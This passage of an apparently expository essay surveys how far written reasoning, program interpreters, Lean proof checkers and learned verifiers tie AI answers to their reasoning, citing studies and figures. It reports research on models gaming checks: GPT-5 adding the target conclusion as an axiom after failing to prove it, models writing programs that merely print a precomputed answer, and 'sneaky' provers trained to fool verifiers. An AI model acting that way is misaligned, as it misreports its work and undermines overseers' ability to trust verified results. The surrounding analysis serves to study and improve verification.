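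Even when the branches contain reasoning, the search only chooses which branch to keep. A search over the ticket problem might have two branches, "three tickets cost 42" and "three tickets cost 40", and keep the one with 42. An ordinary language model then completes that branch. It can still see the question, so it can answer without using the branch's reasoning. If it writes 8 and would also have written 8 after the other branch, the search made no difference to the answer.

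### Search written out by the model

A model can also write out what looks like a search without any program running one. Schultz and colleagues call this internal search. They trained their model on search trees written as text, so that in a single response it lists candidate moves, follows some further, evaluates the resulting positions and names a final move. The larger the tree they asked for, the better the model played. In one chess position, it first rated a queen move to d6 highest. After writing out one further step for each of its top three moves, it switched to a queen capture on g6, the only winning move.

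The written tree had the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions, but this figure doesn't measure whether the final move came from the tree. The model writes the final move with the original position still in its context, so it could choose a move that the tree doesn't support. The chess example suggests that the tree helped, but a stronger test would be to alter one of the written evaluations and check whether the final move changed.

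Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Semantics* that a written search can be useful even when it is about a different problem. They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training examples included a record of a search by A*, a standard path-finding algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells it could visit next. It repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest total of steps from the start plus estimated steps to the goal, and adds that cell's neighbours to the list. The record, or trace, has an entry for each cell the algorithm adds to the list or finishes with.

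For comparison, they trained other models on the same mazes and correct paths but paired each maze with the search trace from an unrelated maze. The table shows the share of new mazes each model solved. Each of these models was trained and tested on the same type of maze.

| Traces in training | Mazes without loops | Mazes with random walls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | not reported |
| Correct | 79.9% | 56.2% |
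| Swapped | 83.3% | 89.1% |

Models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid search of the maze they were solving, yet they did as well as or better than models trained on correct traces, and far better than a model that wrote no trace. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the benefit of the traces doesn't come from what they mean to a reader. The traces probably work like filler.

This is strong evidence that a model can need its written search even when the search doesn't make sense. It is weaker evidence about models that learned from correct traces. On mazes without loops, 97.7% of such a model's correct paths came with a fully valid trace, and a valid trace has to lead to the same path. That model may well have used its trace. This could even explain why it did worse, because a mistake in the trace would mislead a model that follows it but not one that has learned to ignore its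 content. Editing one model's trace and checking whether its path changes could settle the question, which comparing differently trained models can't do.

Other results make it less likely that the models carry out the search they describe. On mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, a model's accuracy fell to 16.2%, and only 51.8% of its correct paths came with a valid trace. On 100 grids with no obstacles between start and goal, all of which a real A* search solves easily, a model solved just 5 and often kept writing until it ran out of space.

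Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the correctness of the path widened the gap between accuracy and trace validity. On mazes with random walls, it raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct traces from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On mazes without loops, the model trained on swapped traces reached 99.5% accuracy, still without a single valid trace. One wrong entry makes a whole trace invalid, so some of these traces may have been largely correct. But a reader who relied on the traces would often have seen a search that couldn't have produced the path.

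When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped some of the traces, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as they swapped more. *Position* (2025), a follow-up by the same group, takes this as a sign that models benefit from a consistent pattern in the training data rather than from correct reasoning. The group also found similar results when it trained Qwen3-8B, an existing language model, on the mazes. These findings don't extend to all written reasoning, since the models He and colleagues tested on competition maths did need the content of their reasoning.

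### What the tree leaves unexplained

In a real search, the choice among candidate moves depends on the tree, and anyone can recompute that choice from the visit counts. A person can also follow any line of play in the tree and check the value the network gave the resulting position. If someone shows that a value of 0.6 should have been 0.3, they can rerun the search with the corrected value to see whether the mistake changed the choice.

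Neither the tree nor the rule explains why the network gave that position 0.6. The value comes from many layers of computation, which are no easier to interpret than a latent state. The tree therefore leaves out part of what a person would want to know about the move, and that part can be large. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines a Leela network that plays at grandmaster level from its priors alone, so most of the skill behind its moves must be in the network before any search begins.

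The priors also determine which moves the search tries at all. If the network in the two-move example had given capturing a prior of 0.99 and retreating 0.01, the first 1,088 simulations would all have gone to capturing. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 simulations per move in training, so a move with a strong enough prior could take up most of a search that size. A reader of the tree would find hundreds of lines that begin with the capture and no explanation of why the retreat wasn't tried.

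Designers can weaken this effect by altering the priors. In AlphaGo Zero's training games, random noise makes up a quarter of each prior at the current position, so that the program may try any move. Schultz and colleagues divide 5% of the probability equally among all legal moves. Both changes make the search more likely to visit unlikely moves, but the program still relies on the network to value them.

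In Schultz and colleagues' version of external search, the model itself works out the board after each move, without a game program to apply the rules. On random boards unlike those in normal games, it got the new position right 99.6% of the time. A tree with thousands of positions could therefore contain some that the rules don't allow, and the visit counts would include them. AlphaGo Zero avoids such errors because its search uses the exact rules of Go to produce every position.

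## What do program interpreters and proof checkers guarantee?

Arithmetic, logic and programming languages, like Go, have exact rules that a program can apply without learning anything. Designers use these rules in two ways to tie an answer to its reasoning. A language model can translate the question into a program or a set of logical formulas, from which an interpreter or solver computes the answer. Alternatively, a system can look for a formal proof of its answer and release the answer only if a proof checker accepts the proof.

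### Letting an interpreter compute the answer

A basket holds 17 apples and someone takes 3. To find out how many are left, a language model might write three lines of Python:

apples = 17

taken = 3

answer = apples − taken

A Python interpreter runs the lines in order and returns 14. If someone changes 17 to 18 before running the program, the interpreter must return 15, even though the number in the question is still 17. It never receives the question and has no other way to work out the answer.

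If P is the program and f stands for running it, then

A = f(P)

Program interpreters and proof checkers give a stronger guarantee than a language model that answers from the written reasoning with the question deleted, because the model could still misread the reasoning.

Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) built a system of this kind in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. A language model breaks the question into subquestions, which it writes as comments, and writes code under each one. The code is Python for maths problems and Datalog, a language of facts and rules, for some factual questions. For household robots, the code states a goal for a planning program. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) developed a similar method in *PAL* at about the same time, using only Python.

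Both groups mainly used Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Lyu and colleagues removed parts of their system to see what each contributed to its accuracy on the grade-school maths set GSM8K:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 19.6% |
| Ordinary written reasoning | 63.3% |
| Program with comments, run by the interpreter | 72.3% |
| Program without comments, run by the interpreter | 72.8% |
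| Program with comments, result predicted by Codex | 21.5% |

Codex could often write a correct program but rarely predict its output. When it had to predict the output itself, it scored barely higher than when it answered immediately, so nearly all of the system's advantage came from running the code.

Gao and colleagues found the same weakness in ordinary written reasoning. They replaced one number in each GSM8K question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Accuracy fell from 65.6% to 23.1% with written reasoning, but only from 72.0% to 61.2% with programs. In 16 of 25 cases they examined, the written reasoning was almost the same for the large numbers as for the small ones, so most of these failures were probably arithmetic mistakes.

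### Comments don't run

Python skips comments, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. If a comment has 18 apples but the code below it has 17, Python still uses 17 and the answer is 14. Someone who reads only the comments may misunderstand how the system reached its answer.

The comments can still affect the answer indirectly, because the language model writes them before the code and can use them when writing it. Lyu and colleagues found that leaving the comments out made no real difference on GSM8K but lowered accuracy from 58.9% to 9.3% on a set of puzzles about family relationships. The comments seem to help the model translate these puzzles into code, just as ordinary written reasoning helps a model answer, but nothing forces the code to agree with them.

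The comments and the code sometimes disagree. Each comment lists the earlier subquestions that its step depends on. Lyu and colleagues tried discarding programs whose code used a result that the comment hadn't listed, or didn't use one that it had. Together with a check that the listed dependencies formed a valid order, this lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 80.0% to 75.0%, so some of the programs behind the higher score must have had comments that misdescribed the code.

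### A program that already contains the answer

A model could also subtract 3 from 17 before it writes any code, then produce the single line

answer = 14

with a comment explaining that 3 of the 17 apples are gone. The formula A = f(P) still holds. Changing the 14 to 15 changes the output, so the answer depends on the program and follows from it by a fixed rule. But the program contains no reasoning. The model did the subtraction elsewhere, and editing the comment has no effect.

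Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, measured how often models that reason at length try to solve a problem themselves before writing a program to solve it. They collected 2,000 attempts by three open models at scheduling meetings, planning visits to friends, solving logic grid puzzles and stacking blocks. The instructions told the models to leave the solving to the program. Even so, in 85% of the attempts the models tried to solve the problem in their written reasoning, and in 77% they reached a complete answer before starting the code.

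Most programs then computed the answer again from the beginning. Using a language model as judge, the researchers sorted the 1,791 programs that ran by how much they took from the earlier reasoning. Where that reasoning had reached a wrong answer, they also checked whether the program corrected it:

| Type of program | Number | Correct when the earlier answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prints the earlier answer | 47 | 0 of 19 |
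| Has some earlier decisions built in | 88 | 1 of 13 |
| Searches in an order that leads to the earlier answer | 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Computes the answer independently | 1,628 | 32% of 84 |

Few programs copied the complete answer, and 40 of the 47 that did came from GPT-OSS-120B's 100 attempts to plan visits in Python. The 26 copied answers that were correct all passed the usual test, which checks only a program's output.

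Computing the answer independently didn't remove every error from the earlier reasoning. Of the 84 independent programs in the table, 37 printed the same wrong answer as the reasoning. A model that misreads a condition in the question can make the same mistake in its reasoning and its code. The judge may also have missed some subtle copying from the reasoning.

Warning the models not to solve the problem themselves had a limited effect. The number of plans GPT-OSS-120B copied fell from 40 to 0 under one warning and to 1 under another. But under the first warning, the number of its programs with some decisions built in rose from 11 to 15. Those programs described the problem properly but still visited friends in an order the model had chosen beforehand.

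### Hiding the numbers from the reasoner

Amonkar and colleagues found a more reliable remedy. They replaced every time, place and duration in the question with a placeholder name and gave the real values only to the running program. In the apples problem, the model would read that a basket holds N1 apples and someone takes N2. It could write

answer = N1 − N2

but not 14, because it would never see the 17 or the 3.

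On the two sets of problems where they tried this, it removed 97% of the text in which models solved the problem themselves. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, which could be due to chance. However, the reasoning became 54% longer for one of the two models. In the longest examples, the extra text dealt with making the program work for values that the model couldn't see.

Two-stage text systems and attention masks hide the question from the answerer, whereas placeholders hide part of it from the reasoner. If v stands for the hidden values, the answer is now

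A = f(P, v)

Changing 17 to 20 in the question changes the answer without changing the program. This bypass is harmless because the program, which anyone can read, determines exactly how the values affect the answer. One can therefore test an ordinary program by replacing the inputs with new values and checking that the output changes as it should, which it won't if the program only prints 14.

### Mistakes that running the program can't reveal

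An interpreter guarantees that the answer follows from the program, but not that the program matches the question. If a question asked how many apples were left after someone took all but 3 of 17, a careless translation would subtract 3 from 17, and Python would return 14 without an error. Lyu and colleagues accept that their guarantee covers only the second stage, when the program runs, and that the translation "is still opaque".

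The model often makes the most important decision during translation. In one example from Gao and colleagues, the question lists furniture and food and asks how many vegetables there are. The model writes a list with two potatoes, a cauliflower, a lettuce, a cabbage and two onions, and Python adds them up to get 7. The interpreter guarantees the addition but doesn't check whether the model chose the right items as vegetables.

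Facts about the world raise the same problem. To answer whether a pear would sink in water, Lyu and colleagues' system first has the language model state the densities of pears and water, then turns them into Datalog facts for a program to compare. If the model states a wrong density, the program can give a wrong answer even though it compares the numbers correctly.

Lyu and colleagues asked people to check programs that had given correct answers. The reviewers judged 92% of the programs for maths problems fully correct, but only 66.7% of those for StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions. One program correctly answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's conquests after falsely stating that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India. Because these questions have only two possible answers, wrong facts often lead to the right one. The system was also less accurate on StrategyQA than ordinary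 written reasoning (63.0% against 72.5%), partly because Codex made many syntax errors in Datalog.

*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) uses logic solvers instead of ordinary programs. A language model turns a puzzle into formulas, and a solver works out what follows from them. Pan and colleagues describe the result as faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". When the solver reports an error, the language model revises its formulas. This can fix syntax errors, but a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning produces no error message.

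Errors can also enter Pan and colleagues' system after the solver has finished. A solver may return a list of positions, such as convertible 1, tractor 2, minivan 3, when the user wanted to know which vehicle is oldest. They tested both fixed rules and a language model for converting such results into answers. With fixed rules, the solver's output determines the answer, but a language model could misreport the result, and the solver's guarantee wouldn't cover that mistake.

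### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. One such statement is that for any real numbers a, b and c, if a > b and b > c, then a > c. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an expression of that type, much as the number 17 has the type "whole number". It checks a proof by confirming that the expression has the type that represents the statement.

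Lean makes this check with a program called the kernel, which confirms that each part of the expression follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results by a short list of fixed rules. Nobody has to trust the search programs and language models that can help build the expression, because the kernel checks what they produce. A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through, but the kernel is small enough for experts to examine closely.

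The kernel checks only that a proof follows from the axioms it uses. Anyone can declare a new axiom in Lean, including the statement they want to prove, and then prove that statement in one line. Lean also lets users write "sorry" as a placeholder for a missing proof in unfinished work. A system that releases only proved results must therefore reject proofs that contain "sorry" or rely on unapproved axioms.

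Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's combination of search and reinforcement learning to proofs in Lean. Lean serves the same role as the rules of Go in AlphaGo Zero. In 2024, AlphaProof solved three of that year's six International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Experts first translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof then generated candidate solutions and tried to prove or disprove them by searching possible proof steps.

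AlphaProof's training needed far more problems than experts could translate, so a language model translated about a million of them. Translation errors matter less in training, because a proof of a mistranslated problem is still valid practice. In the competition, the same error would have led AlphaProof to solve the wrong problem.

### Producing an answer and approving one

An interpreter and a proof checker constrain answers in different ways. The interpreter produces the answer, so the answer is a function of the program. A proof checker receives an answer that already exists. If S is the formal statement that 14 apples are left, and π is a proof, the rule is

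release 14 only if the kernel accepts π as a proof of S

The answer 14 may come from a calculation, a guess or an answer book. Editing the proof can't change it to 15. If the edit breaks the proof, the system releases no answer, and if someone substitutes another valid proof, the system still releases 14. The answer therefore depends on whether the system has a valid proof, and hardly at all on which one.

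Both designs achieve entailment, but neither shows how the model arrived at the program or the proof. The model may have remembered the result from its training data and then built a proof to fit. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of AI in mathematics, makes the related point that a model can fail to capture the underlying ideas and still produce a formalisation that Lean accepts.

Whether a model chose its answer before or after writing its reasoning matters less for a formal proof than for ordinary written reasoning. Post hoc reasoning in words is a problem because a model can make weak support sound convincing. A formal proof that a model wrote to justify an earlier guess is as valid as one that led to the answer. But it is poor evidence of how the model reasons, and it won't help predict what the model will do on a question that has no proof.

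### Does the formal statement match the question?

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without asking for proofs. Lean can confirm that a translation is well formed but not that it matches the textbook, so two language models graded the translations. Their verdicts agreed with the majority verdict of human reviewers in 91.5% of a random sample.

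An agent built on GPT-5.2, which could search Lean's library and test its drafts, wrote well-formed statements in 87.2% of its attempts. The graders accepted only 57.7% of all attempts. People reviewed the 67 well-formed statements that the graders rejected and confirmed that 54 were wrong.

According to one of the textbook statements, a nonempty set of square matrices must contain the identity matrix if it contains the product of any two of its members and the inverse of each member. Lean's main library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore met every condition in the Lean version but did not contain the identity, so the Lean version was false.

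That error is fairly safe, because nobody can prove a false statement, so the system would release nothing. Errors that make a statement weaker are more dangerous. Zhang and colleagues also found translations that were true by definition or had impossible conditions. Lean would accept an easy proof of these, and someone who looked only at the certificate would think the system had proved the textbook's claim.

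When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 access to Lean's error messages and no other tools, the number of accepted translations rose from 45 to 127, and the number of well-formed but rejected translations rose from 9 to 76. The messages help a model write something that Lean can read, but it may no longer be what the textbook meant.

Newer models do much better. Without any tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote well-formed statements 94.3% and 96.0% of the time, and GPT-5.2, the only grader, accepted 83.3% of the statements from each. Two AI models then reviewed the 54 rejections and attributed 4 to the translation and most of the rest to the grader. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, so it was judging its own work, and nobody reviewed the accepted translations. Still, translation errors now seem uncommon for textbook mathematics, where most of the definitions already exist in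 Lean's library.

Earlier systems had done much worse when checked by hand. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) reports that 67% of one set of automatic translations were accurate, very different from the figure a language model had given as judge. People make mistakes too. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found errors in the formal statements of a widely used set of competition problems. Some statements omitted part of the problem or added assumptions that made it easier, yet an AI system received full credit for proving them.

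### Separating the translator from the prover

A model that writes both the statement and the proof could choose a statement that is easy to prove. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, looked for this behaviour in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems in ordinary English. They found no systematic sign of it when a model translated the problem and wrote the proof in a single pass. The models usually reported that they couldn't find a proof, and 94–98% of their true-or-false verdicts were right.

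The researchers then split the work into two stages. In the first, a model wrote the premises as Lean axioms and the conclusion as a theorem. In the second, a model was given this translation, told not to change it, and asked to prove the theorem. The share of correct verdicts fell to between 70% and 91%.

GPT-5 often added axioms in the second stage. Kim and colleagues analysed 105 such cases from 909 runs, and in 59 of them the new axiom was the conclusion itself. This tended to happen after other attempts at a proof had failed. A program could prevent it by rejecting any proof that uses an axiom missing from the first stage.

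DeepSeek-R1's errors were harder to detect because they were in the translation. In one example, a premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The proof needs a further premise that the Tokyo Games were the last summer Olympics. GPT-5 kept Tokyo and the last Olympics distinct in its translation, couldn't prove the conclusion, added the conclusion as an axiom, and then reported that the answer was uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as though it referred to the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. Comparing the two stages doesn't reveal this error, because the second stage changed nothing.

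Separating the stages therefore moved the errors instead of removing them. The design may have encouraged GPT-5's additions, because the second stage couldn't send a bad translation back to the first.

### Translators that correct mistakes

Some researchers want to check ordinary written reasoning by translating each step into Lean. This works only if the translator preserves mistakes. If a model writes that 17 − 3 is 13 and the translator turns this into 17 − 3 = 14, Lean will accept the translation even though the original step was wrong.

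Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) call this silent correction in *FaithformBench*. They took steps that people had marked as valid, altered them to make them invalid, and gave both versions to eight translation systems. A proving program then tried to prove or disprove each translation. If it proved the translation of an invalid step, the translator had almost certainly changed the meaning. The test can't detect every change, because a wrong translation can still have the right truth value.

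All four systems that developers had specially trained for translation often made invalid steps provable, and the better a system was at translating valid steps, the more often it did so. One of them, Kimina, correctly declared x a real number when it translated the original version of a problem, but declared x a natural number when it translated an altered version. The problem included the assumption that 3ˣ = 5, which no natural number satisfies. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the invalid conclusion became provable. General-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, made invalid steps provable much less often. This may be because special training uses mostly true statements, which rewards a translator for producing something provable.

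### What a certificate covers in new mathematics

AI systems now produce new results faster than mathematicians can read the proofs, which makes automatic checking more valuable. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) writes that there are major AI-driven results in all areas of mathematics. The conjecture in his title is about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces in any number of dimensions. It concerns how many edges someone may need to follow to get from one corner to another, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, and it holds that this number never exceeds some fixed polynomial in the number of faces and dimensions. OpenAI disproved it with AI in November 2026, and the proof passed Lean's check.

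Lean has checked the proof, so a mathematician who wants to confirm this result doesn't have to follow it. They only have to check that the final statement contradicts the conjecture and that the Lean definitions of polyhedron, face, edge and distance are the usual ones, which is much quicker than inspecting a long and difficult proof.

The certificate may also cover less than the accompanying paper. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), OpenAI released six papers in December 2026 on spaces that have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, which is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers also state that there are infinitely many such spaces, which the Lean proof doesn't cover.

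Many results have no certificate. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 188 papers in computer science, combinatorics and related fields that an unreleased OpenAI model had produced by October 2026, and marks which groups have Lean proofs. It quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

### Which questions can be formalised?

Pan and colleagues cover four kinds of problem: deduction from stated rules, logic with words such as "every" and "some", arranging objects under constraints, and analytical puzzles from law school entrance tests. In all four, the question states the relevant facts, and exact rules determine the answer. The same is true of arithmetic word problems, many scheduling and planning tasks, and most of mathematics.

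A question can be stated exactly and still go unanswered. A search over schedules can take too long to finish, and a true mathematical statement may have no proof that any system can find. A system that releases only checked answers then gives no answer, while an ordinary language model would still give one. Strict checking therefore makes a system answer fewer questions.

Many everyday questions can be formalised only in part. A program can compare the densities of a pear and water, but someone has to supply them. Other questions use words that have no exact definition. *Chain of Code* (2023) gives the example of counting the sarcastic remarks in a text, where Python can do the counting but nobody can write an exact rule for recognising sarcasm. The language model writes a program that calls an undefined function for detecting sarcasm, and when the interpreter reaches that call, the model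 supplies the result. The final count follows exactly from the individual judgements, but each judgement is a language model's answer with no program or proof to support it. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, this method reached 84% accuracy, 12 points higher than ordinary written reasoning.

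## Can a learned verifier make the reasoning count?

Where no exact rule exists, a designer can train a verifier to score proposed solutions. A system can use these scores to choose which answer to release or to train the model that writes the solutions, called the generator. But a learned verifier makes mistakes, and its score may depend on something other than the reasoning.

### Scoring answers and scoring steps

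An outcome verifier gives each solution a single score, the estimated chance that its final answer is right. Developers can train one on solutions and an answer key. A step verifier, also called a process reward model, estimates whether each step is correct.

After the first mistake in a solution, it is unclear whether later steps should count as correct. If a step in the ticket problem wrongly gives the cost of three tickets as 38, the next step, 50 − 38 = 12, is valid subtraction but gives the wrong change. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) therefore labels the whole solution up to a given step, so every step after an error also counts as faulty.

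A system can compare solutions by multiplying the scores of each solution's steps. Three steps with scores of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.97 give 0.90. If the verifier gives the false cost of 38 a score of 0.10 and leaves the other two scores unchanged, the product is 0.09. In a method called best-of-N, the generator writes N solutions and the system returns the answer from the highest-scoring solution.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI compared the two kinds of verifier in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). People labelled 800,000 steps in solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written to competition maths problems. Given up to 1,860 solutions per problem, the step verifier picked a right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. The outcome verifier did only slightly better than a majority vote among the answers. On newer science and maths exams, with 100 solutions per problem, the step verifier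 scored 72.9%, the outcome verifier 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

The two large verifiers learned from different solutions, but the verifier trained on step labels also did better in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both. However, Lightman and colleagues graded the chosen solutions by their final answers and didn't train the generator on the verifier's scores. Their results therefore show that judging steps helps a system find right answers, but don't show that the reasoning it chose was sound.

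### How far to trust an accepted answer

Suppose a generator is right 40% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 36 of the 40 right ones and 12 of the 60 wrong ones. An accepted answer is then right with probability

36 / (36 + 12) = 75%

Repeated attempts can undo this improvement. On a problem that the generator never solves, every attempt has a 20% chance of getting a wrong answer accepted. With 16 independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is

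1 − 0.8¹⁶ ≈ 97%

Suppose the 40% is an average over two equally common kinds of problem, one that the generator solves 80% of the time and one that it never solves. With one attempt per problem, 75% of accepted answers are still right. If the system instead tries each problem up to 16 times and releases the first answer that passes, it answers nearly every problem, but only about 48% of the released answers are right. Most of the extra answers are to problems the generator can't solve.

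Averages like the 20% also hide differences between mistakes. A verifier might catch most errors but always accept one kind, and a generator that has learned to make that kind of error would get past it every time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore requires a limit on the chance of accepting each false claim, whatever strategy the generator uses. Measuring a verifier's average accuracy on a test set can't establish such a limit.

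### Training a verifier against a deceptive generator

One way to find a verifier's weak spots is to train a generator to exploit them. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with grade-school maths in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. Their generator, called a prover, was a single language model trained to play two roles. Both roles earned rewards for solutions that convinced the verifier, but the helpful prover's solutions had to be correct and the sneaky prover's had to be wrong.

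In each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from the earlier provers, then trained the prover against it. In their main experiment, the verifier's original training had used a thousandth as much computation as the prover's. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find convincing wrong solutions, and its mistakes became subtler. Three separately trained attackers tried to fool a verifier ten times larger after its first round, and none succeeded within 8,000 training steps. The method worked badly when the verifier was far smaller than the prover or the same size.

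Kirchner and colleagues also gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. A prover trained only to get right answers became very accurate, but its solutions became hard to check and, late in training, largely unintelligible. The helpful prover's solutions stayed as easy to check as the original model's. The helpful prover was more accurate than the original model but less accurate than the prover trained only to get right answers.

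They distinguish this from knowing how the model reasoned. A legible solution lets someone check the answer, but the prover may have reached that answer in another way. They suggest that a model could avoid the loss of accuracy by keeping its chain of thought separate from the proof it presents. The verifier would then judge a text that the answer doesn't need to depend on.

### A verifier for the verifier

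*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, applies learned verification to proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. The researchers first trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and then score it 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with minor gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier's reward was one minus the absolute difference between its score and an expert's.

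Under this reward, a verifier that gives a bad proof a score of 0 earns full marks even if it invents the flaws it lists. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed flaws exist and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for proofs stayed as accurate as before. Because the meta-verifier also produced these ratings, part of the rise could reflect its biases rather than better criticism.

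They then trained the generator to write a proof and assess it. When both are in the right format, the generator's reward is

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × assessment score

The assessment score is high when the generator predicts the verifier's score and describes real flaws. If a proof deserves 0, the generator gets 0.24 for assessing it accurately and nothing for claiming it is perfect. Before this training, the generator tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws.

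For the hardest problems, the system keeps a pool of proofs, checks each one 64 times and uses the criticisms to write better versions. It stops when a proof passes all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Such a strict rule needs a verifier that almost never rejects a correct proof. The verifier in the arithmetic above accepts right answers 90% of the time, so it would accept the same right answer all 64 times only about 0.1% of the time. For 90% of correct proofs to pass, each check would have to accept them 99.8% of the time. Repeated checks also don't help with an error that the verifier misses every time.

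Mathematicians graded the best proofs. The system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Every problem it fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 checks.

Unlike in the ticket problem, the proof in these competitions is the answer, so there is no separate result that could be reached without relying on it.

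### How well current models grade proofs

Verifying a proof is harder when the mistakes are subtle and the grader has to decide how much they matter. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which gave them 48 solutions to grade from 0 to 7. They measured how well the LLMs' grades agreed with human grades on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The scale weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a seven-point error counts 49 times as much as a one-point error.

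Two human experts agreed at 0.76. All the AI models stayed below 0.70 when given a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best reached 0.53 without them. Ospanov and colleagues examined four models more closely and found that three gave marks that were too high, by about 1.4 to 2.2 points on average.

Ospanov and colleagues improved the grades by having a model argue for each possible mark and then rate how fair each argument was. The method chooses which mark to examine next by adding a bonus for marks it has seldom examined, much as AlphaZero's search chooses moves. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement from 0.45, with an ordinary majority vote, to 0.63. However, it needs a reference solution, so it can't be used on unsolved problems.

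Accepting or rejecting a proof is easier than giving partial credit. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) finds that a cheap model can be good enough for pass-or-fail grading when it has a reference solution. This may partly explain why DeepSeek's system did so well using a verifier with only three possible scores.

### Do step verifiers judge the steps?

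A verifier receives the question, the reasoning and the answer, so it could score a solution highly without checking the reasoning. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed parts of this input and measured how much the score changed. Deleting every step and leaving only the final answer had the largest effect, and deleting the question usually had the smallest.

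The verifiers' choices barely changed without the question either. When one verifier picked the best of 16 solutions from a Qwen maths model, average accuracy was 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it. Xu and colleagues conclude that verifiers check whether a solution is consistent with itself rather than whether it solves the problem. But a solution often repeats most of the question. Someone who reads "three tickets at 14 each cost 42, and the customer paid 50" can check the rest without seeing the original. Replacing the question with an unrelated one sometimes lowered accuracy much more. When a verifier chose among eight solutions from a small Llama model, accuracy fell from 35.2% to 24.0%, slightly below the model's 24.8% without a verifier.

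The large effect of deleting the steps shows only that the score depends on steps being present. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) kept the steps but added false assumptions to them. One verifier gave some of the altered solutions very low scores but scored many others almost the same as before, and another lowered its scores less overall. Rewording the steps without changing their meaning had little effect on either verifier's scores. This means the verifiers often failed to detect changes in the logic, even though they were not simply responding to style.

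Part of the problem is how developers label the training data. A common method is to have a model complete a solution eight times from a given step and label the step correct if any attempt reaches the right answer. A capable model can recover from a mistake, so this method labels some wrong steps as correct. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with two alternatives. It tests the resulting verifiers by best-of-8 selection and on ProcessBench, where a verifier has to find the first wrong step or indicate that there is none. The ProcessBench score is 2ab / (a + b), where a is the share of faulty solutions in which the verifier finds the first wrong step and b is the share of sound solutions that it passes, so a verifier that passes every solution scores zero.

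| Source of step labels | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the solution from each step | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model's judgement | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Across the two columns, the verifiers that chose more right answers were worse at finding mistakes. The differences in best-of-8 accuracy are small, and a majority vote with no verifier scored 66.2%, higher than all three. Zhang and colleagues also found that four published step verifiers gave their lowest score more than 40% of the time to the final step, which usually states the answer. Since the lowest score affects the product most, these verifiers worked much like outcome verifiers.

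Zhang and colleagues' own verifiers did better. They were trained only on examples where the first and second methods agreed on the location of the error. The larger verifier scored 78.3 on ProcessBench. It found about 66% of the errors in the benchmark's 521 solutions that had a right answer but a faulty step, while verifiers from other developers averaged below 30% across the four problem sets.

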